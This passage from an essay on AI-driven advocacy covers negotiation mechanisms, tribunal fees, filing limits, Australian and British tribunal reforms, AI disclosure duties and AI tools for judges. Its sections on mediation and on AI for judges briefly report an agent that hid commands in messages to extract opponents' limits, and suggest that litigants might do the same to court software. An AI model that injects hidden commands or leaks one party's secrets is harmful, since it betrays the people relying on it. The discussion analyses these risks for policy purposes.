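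The usual reply is that the homeowner and the builder could each enter their limit confidentially into a neutral system, which would reveal only whether a deal exists. If the homeowner enters £45,000 and the builder enters £55,000, the system announces a settlement at the midpoint, £50,000. Neither has shown weakness to the other, and the process takes a minute.

But each can get a better deal by entering a false figure. If the homeowner enters £49,000, the midpoint rises to £52,000. If the builder also shifts his figure and enters £48,000, the system finds no overlap and reports that no deal is possible, although both would gladly have settled. They can try again, but expecting a second round gives them even less reason to be honest in the first.

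Better AI can't fully remove this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when each side's limit is private, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. *TERMS-Bench* scores AI negotiators against the ceiling set by their result. A neutral system may still do much better than two people arguing.

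Facts are easier to handle than limits because a system can check them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit in advance to a protocol under which their agents ask every permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. A job applicant could then learn about maternity leave without revealing an interest in it. In the building dispute, a neutral system could examine the builder's photograph of damage caused by the homeowner's plumber and adjust its forecast for both sides without showing it to the homeowner. The homeowner might reasonably object to losing money over evidence they can't see or answer.

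A system that holds both sides' secrets would also be worth attacking. The greediest agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition got its opponents to reveal their positions by hiding commands in ordinary messages. If the builder's agent could do this to the mediator, it would learn the least the homeowner would accept and offer exactly that. A careful advocate would need evidence that the mediator can resist such messages before telling it anything useful, and for now the advocate would have good reason to hold something back.

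## Which rules stop cheap advocacy from swamping the bodies that decide disputes?

If the parties don't settle, someone has to read their submissions and decide. AI can double the length of a file overnight, but appointing another judge takes much longer, so cases either wait longer or get less attention. Research from before AI suggests that judges do give cases less attention when they have more work. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, cites work by Bert Huang showing that a rise in administrative cases can lead American judges to examine civil appeals less closely. In another study Arbel cites, judges put more work into each case after their courts' caseloads fell.

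A forum can charge more for filing, limit how much people file, make the amount filed matter less to the result, or increase its capacity. A fee is the most obvious way to discourage filing, but employment tribunals in Australia and Britain have responded to AI without raising fees.

### Fees and loser-pays rules

Suppose a worker has a £10,000 claim, and preparing for a hearing costs each side £1,000 without AI or £100 with it. The table gives the lowest chance of winning that makes the claim worth bringing if the worker cares only about the average result.

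| Rule | Neither side uses AI | Only the worker uses AI | Both use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Own costs, plus a £500 filing fee | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| Loser pays both sides' costs | 17% | 10% | 2% |

A filing fee still deters weak claims when advocacy is cheap, because the forum sets the amount. Under a loser-pays rule, workers who lose must pay the employer's legal bill, so the rule loses most of its deterrent effect once AI reduces that bill too. It is most useful while workers have AI and employers still pay lawyers.

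A fee doesn't depend on a claim's merit, though. At £500, it rules out a £400 claim that is certain to succeed, while a £10,000 claim with a 6% chance of success is still worth bringing. Arbel considers the reply that someone with a strong case could borrow the money, but poor people find it hard to borrow and would still owe the lender if they lost. Waiving the fee for people on low incomes helps them but removes the deterrent for everyone who qualifies.

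Britain's employment tribunals charged fees from 2013 to 2017, up to £1,200 for an unfair dismissal claim, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. The Supreme Court struck the fees down after the union UNISON challenged them. It noted that a smaller share of claims had succeeded since the fees began, whereas the share should have risen if fees mainly keep out weak claims.

Loser-pays rules deter weak claims more than strong ones, but their effect also depends on how much a claimant can afford to lose. With a 75% chance of winning and costs of £1,000 a side, the worker would gain £7,000 on average. A one-in-four chance of a £2,000 bill might still deter a worker with £1,500 in savings. Someone with no savings can't pay the bill, so the rule hardly deters them, even from a hopeless claim.

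From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the loser of a medical malpractice case pay the winner's legal fees. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more of their claims and did better with the ones they kept, which suggests that the rule filtered out weak cases. Defendants also spent more on the cases that went ahead. The law exempted people who were too poor to pay, so we can learn little from it about how the rule would affect them.

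Neither kind of rule deals well with people who gain from delay. In Loosemore's rent example, the fee would have to rise from £47 to £240 before a hopeless challenge stopped being worthwhile, and tenants with good cases would have to pay it too. Backdating the rent increase if the tenant loses would remove the gain from waiting and cost winning tenants nothing. Some tenants with reasonable cases might still fear owing several months' increase at once.

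### Limits on documents, hearings and repeat claims

British employment tribunals have limited the time they spend on applications for interim relief. A worker who claims to have been dismissed for whistleblowing can apply for this relief, which can keep them on full pay until the full hearing. They must apply within seven days of losing the job, and tribunals treat the application as an emergency, often postponing other hearings.

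*UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that applications for interim relief have risen from about 20 a year across Great Britain to about 20 a month, often with long documents that look AI-written. *Interim Relief Applications* (5 Essex Chambers, 2026) gives the new figure as 20 a month in each regional office, which would make the increase several times larger.

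Under guidance that took effect on 22 June 2026, a hearing should normally last no more than three hours. The judge reads for an hour, each side speaks for half an hour, and the judge takes an hour to give a decision with reasons. If the parties send more than the judge can read in that hour, the judge may make them pick the most important documents. The tribunals' presidents also reminded judges that the worker must have a "pretty good chance of success", which courts treat as a stricter test than "more likely than not".

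At 20 applications a month, these hearings would take up to 60 hours of judges' time across the country. That is little compared with the 64,000 single cases open at the end of March 2026, up from 45,000 a year earlier. The limit may protect some other people's hearing dates, but it can't reduce the backlog much, and there is no evidence yet of its effect.

Length limits deter hardly anyone from filing. They burden people who find it hard to write briefly, which used to mean people without lawyers. Arbel calls word limits crude for this reason and adds that they are not "AI-proof", because AI summarises so well. But AI's skill at summarising seems to make the limits fairer, because a self-represented worker can have a chatbot cut forty pages to five and check that the important facts are still there. The judge then has only five pages to read. Arbel mentions the word limits that American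 federal appeals courts already use, but gives no figure for the time they save.

A page limit does not reduce the number of claims. On 30 June 2026, the Australian Parliament passed a bill to reduce repeat claims to the Fair Work Commission (Australian Industry Group, 2026). The employment minister, Rishworth (2026), presented it as a response to applications driven by AI and paid agents. The Commission could already dismiss a hopeless application, but the same person could then file another. It can now order that person to get permission before filing again, according to VGSO's *Key changes to Fair Work Act and Fair Work Commission procedures* (2026).

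The power to block repeat claims puts little burden on people with valid claims, but it also doesn't affect most newcomers. *The New Pro Se* found that newcomers filed most of the complaints that looked AI-written. If Australian filers are similar, this power will stop only a small part of the increase in claims.

The new law also lets the Commission decide unfair dismissal claims from written documents, without a hearing, if both parties agree. It took effect on 7 July 2026, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Building Cooperative Workplaces reforms* (2026). Requiring consent protects a worker who explains things better in person than on paper, but it also lets a party who benefits from delay insist on a hearing.

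Another change may save more time. When a worker claims they were sacked for using a workplace right, the Commission no longer has to rule on whether a dismissal happened before it can help with the dispute. It made about 1,400 such rulings between July 2023 and December 2025. These changes generally apply only to new applications, and no results are available yet.

### Duties to check AI-written documents

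The Fair Work Commission received 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026). The Commission's president, Justice Hatcher, links the growth to AI rather than to the labour market. The general manager says budget constraints and several major cases have also put pressure on staff.

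Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to say so in the document and explain how they used it. A person, not another AI tool, must check every fact, quotation and citation, and the party must declare that this was done. Witness statements must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words. If a party breaks these rules, the Commission can give the document less weight, order the party to pay the other side's costs or dismiss the case, as Campbell (2026) explains in *Fair Work Commission AI disclosure rules now in force for employers*.

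Arbel thinks disclosure rules are hopeless because nobody can reliably detect AI text and because, once most people use AI, a label will be about as informative as a note that someone used a search engine. *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) reports that about 40% of the applicants surveyed in research for the Commission had already used AI to prepare or manage their cases.

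The duty to check is more promising because it makes longer documents take more work again. An AI can add sixty citations in a few seconds, but a person then has to look up all sixty. The Commission can also check whether a case exists without knowing who or what wrote the document. Lawyers and other professional representatives must link to each case they cite, which makes the Commission's check quicker.

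But the duty may deter careful workers more than careless ones. A careful worker could spend a weekend checking, or give up a valid claim for fear of having to pay the employer's costs, while a careless one could sign the declaration without reading anything. *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) reports that a self-represented worker won a case at the Commission with AI's help shortly before it published the rules. The duties have been in force for only a few weeks, and there is no published evidence yet of fewer claims, shorter documents or fewer errors.

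Judges can also spend less time on irrelevant material. In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal wrote that judges "are a limited human resource" and will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* that Griffin also described filings that were longer, harder to understand and more aggressive.

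Litigants have less reason to submit extra arguments if they believe those arguments will get no answer. However, people who represent themselves often can't tell which of their arguments are relevant. A judge who skims may miss a good point on page 60, and a losing party who never learns why an argument failed may have an AI submit it again on appeal.

### What overloaded courts have done before

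Judges and legislators can also make claims harder to win. Arbel argues that they have often done this when cases piled up, and compares the rules they adjust to a thermostat. When caseloads rise, they make a rule stricter until caseloads fall. People who can finally afford to go to court may then get less from the law.

The US Supreme Court introduced the plausibility test for federal complaints in *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009). It was worried about the cost of discovery. Arbel cites research by William Hubbard which found that the test had little effect except on self-represented plaintiffs, who had more of their cases dismissed.

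After prisoners' lawsuits surged in the early 1990s, Congress made prisoners complete the prison's own complaints procedure before they could sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court made it harder for workers to prove that an employer had punished them for complaining about discrimination. One of its reasons was that an easier test could encourage frivolous claims and take up the courts' resources.

Caseload was one of the stated reasons in these examples, but they don't show that it was decisive. Some members of Congress may have wanted to restrict prisoners' lawsuits anyway. Overloaded courts can also become too easy on claimants. Curl and colleagues describe how American debt collection suits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some state courts handed cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with lax standards of evidence, which left defendants with less protection.

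In both patterns, people without lawyers did badly, whichever side they were on. Companies that appear in court every week can adapt to a stricter rule or take advantage of a laxer one.

Arbel also expects AI to weaken some of the old filters. A plausibility test keeps out people who can't write a convincing complaint, but AI can write one for almost anybody, and may invent facts if the user isn't careful. Judges might then raise the standard again. *The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed a larger share of the complaints that looked AI-written than of the others, so the filter seems to work so far.

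### AI for judges

Arbel proposes instead that courts use AI themselves. It could label each exhibit, summarise long files and answer a judge's questions about them. In the deposit dispute, an adjudicator could ask whether anything in the eighty pages shows the age of the carpet, then read the invoice the AI finds. Arbel compares such a tool to a law clerk, whose work a judge uses but checks.

The Fair Work Commission is starting with lower-risk uses of AI. It is developing a tool that helps staff check workplace agreements for missing information and possible legal problems before a Commission member decides whether to approve them. It has also considered an AI voice agent to sort helpline calls. It rules out using generative AI to make decisions under the Fair Work Acts, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* page.

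An AI summary may leave out or invent something important. Arbel wrote that the models of the time could overstate their confidence and did worse with very long documents. Current models are much better, but a judge who relies on a summary won't notice if it omits a photograph that would have changed the result. Checking only the facts that matter saves time, as Arbel suggests, but the judge has to know which facts those are.

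People may also object to AI involvement even when the AI is accurate. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has discussed a right to a human decision, and experiments that Arbel cites found that people see human judges as fairer. Arbel thinks that keeping a human judge in charge answers most of this concern. Richard Re, another legal scholar, worries about judges who use AI to draft their opinions. Judges test their reasons partly by writing them out, so a judge who only edits a draft may think less carefully about the case.

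AI also can't speed up everything a judge does. If a perfect summary replaced the hour of reading in a three-hour interim relief hearing, a judge could hear three applications in the time that two take now. But applications have risen twelvefold, even by the lower of the two reported figures.

As with consultation letters, software that reads everything gives people less reason to be brief. Litigants could also test their drafts on a similar model, or hide commands in the text, as one agent did in the negotiation competition. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI is helping Brazil's courts resolve cases faster, but they doubt judges can keep up without giving up meaningful human involvement if filing keeps getting easier. AI reading would therefore work better alongside a page limit than in place of one.

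### More people and less adversarial procedures

Hiring more judges and staff avoids many of these problems but costs money. American civil legal aid receives about $2.7 billion a year and the federal courts about $9.4 billion. Arbel calculates that even diverting all of the legal aid money to the federal courts would increase their budget by no more than 30%, and thinks litigation could plausibly double. Curl and colleagues suggest that a tax on legal services, or on companies that finance lawsuits, could pay for more judges.

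Staff can also settle disputes before a judge sees them. In a pilot, Fair Work Commission staff try to contact both sides of some dismissal disputes within 14 days, often before the employer has written a response. The Commission reports that many cases can end quickly this way, but it has published no figures. A phone call at this stage could save the employer from having its own AI write a long reply.

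Curl and colleagues also propose making cases depend less on the parties' own efforts. American judges can already appoint a neutral expert, whom both parties pay, instead of hearing from one hired by each side. In the homeowner's case, a single surveyor could inspect the damage, which would leave the two AI advocates less to argue about. Judges can also appoint a neutral "special master" to manage complicated parts of a case, such as a dispute over which documents to hand over. These methods would suit large cases better than a £200 deposit dispute, where a surveyor would cost more than the claim.

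For smaller disputes, Curl and colleagues suggest allowing AI arbitration if both sides freely agree. Someone facing an automated debt claim might prefer a quick answer from an AI to years of uncertainty, and judges would have more time for people who want a human decision. But a worker who needs the money this month may choose the AI only because the wait for a judge is too long, so the choice is fair only if the ordinary court stays reasonably quick.
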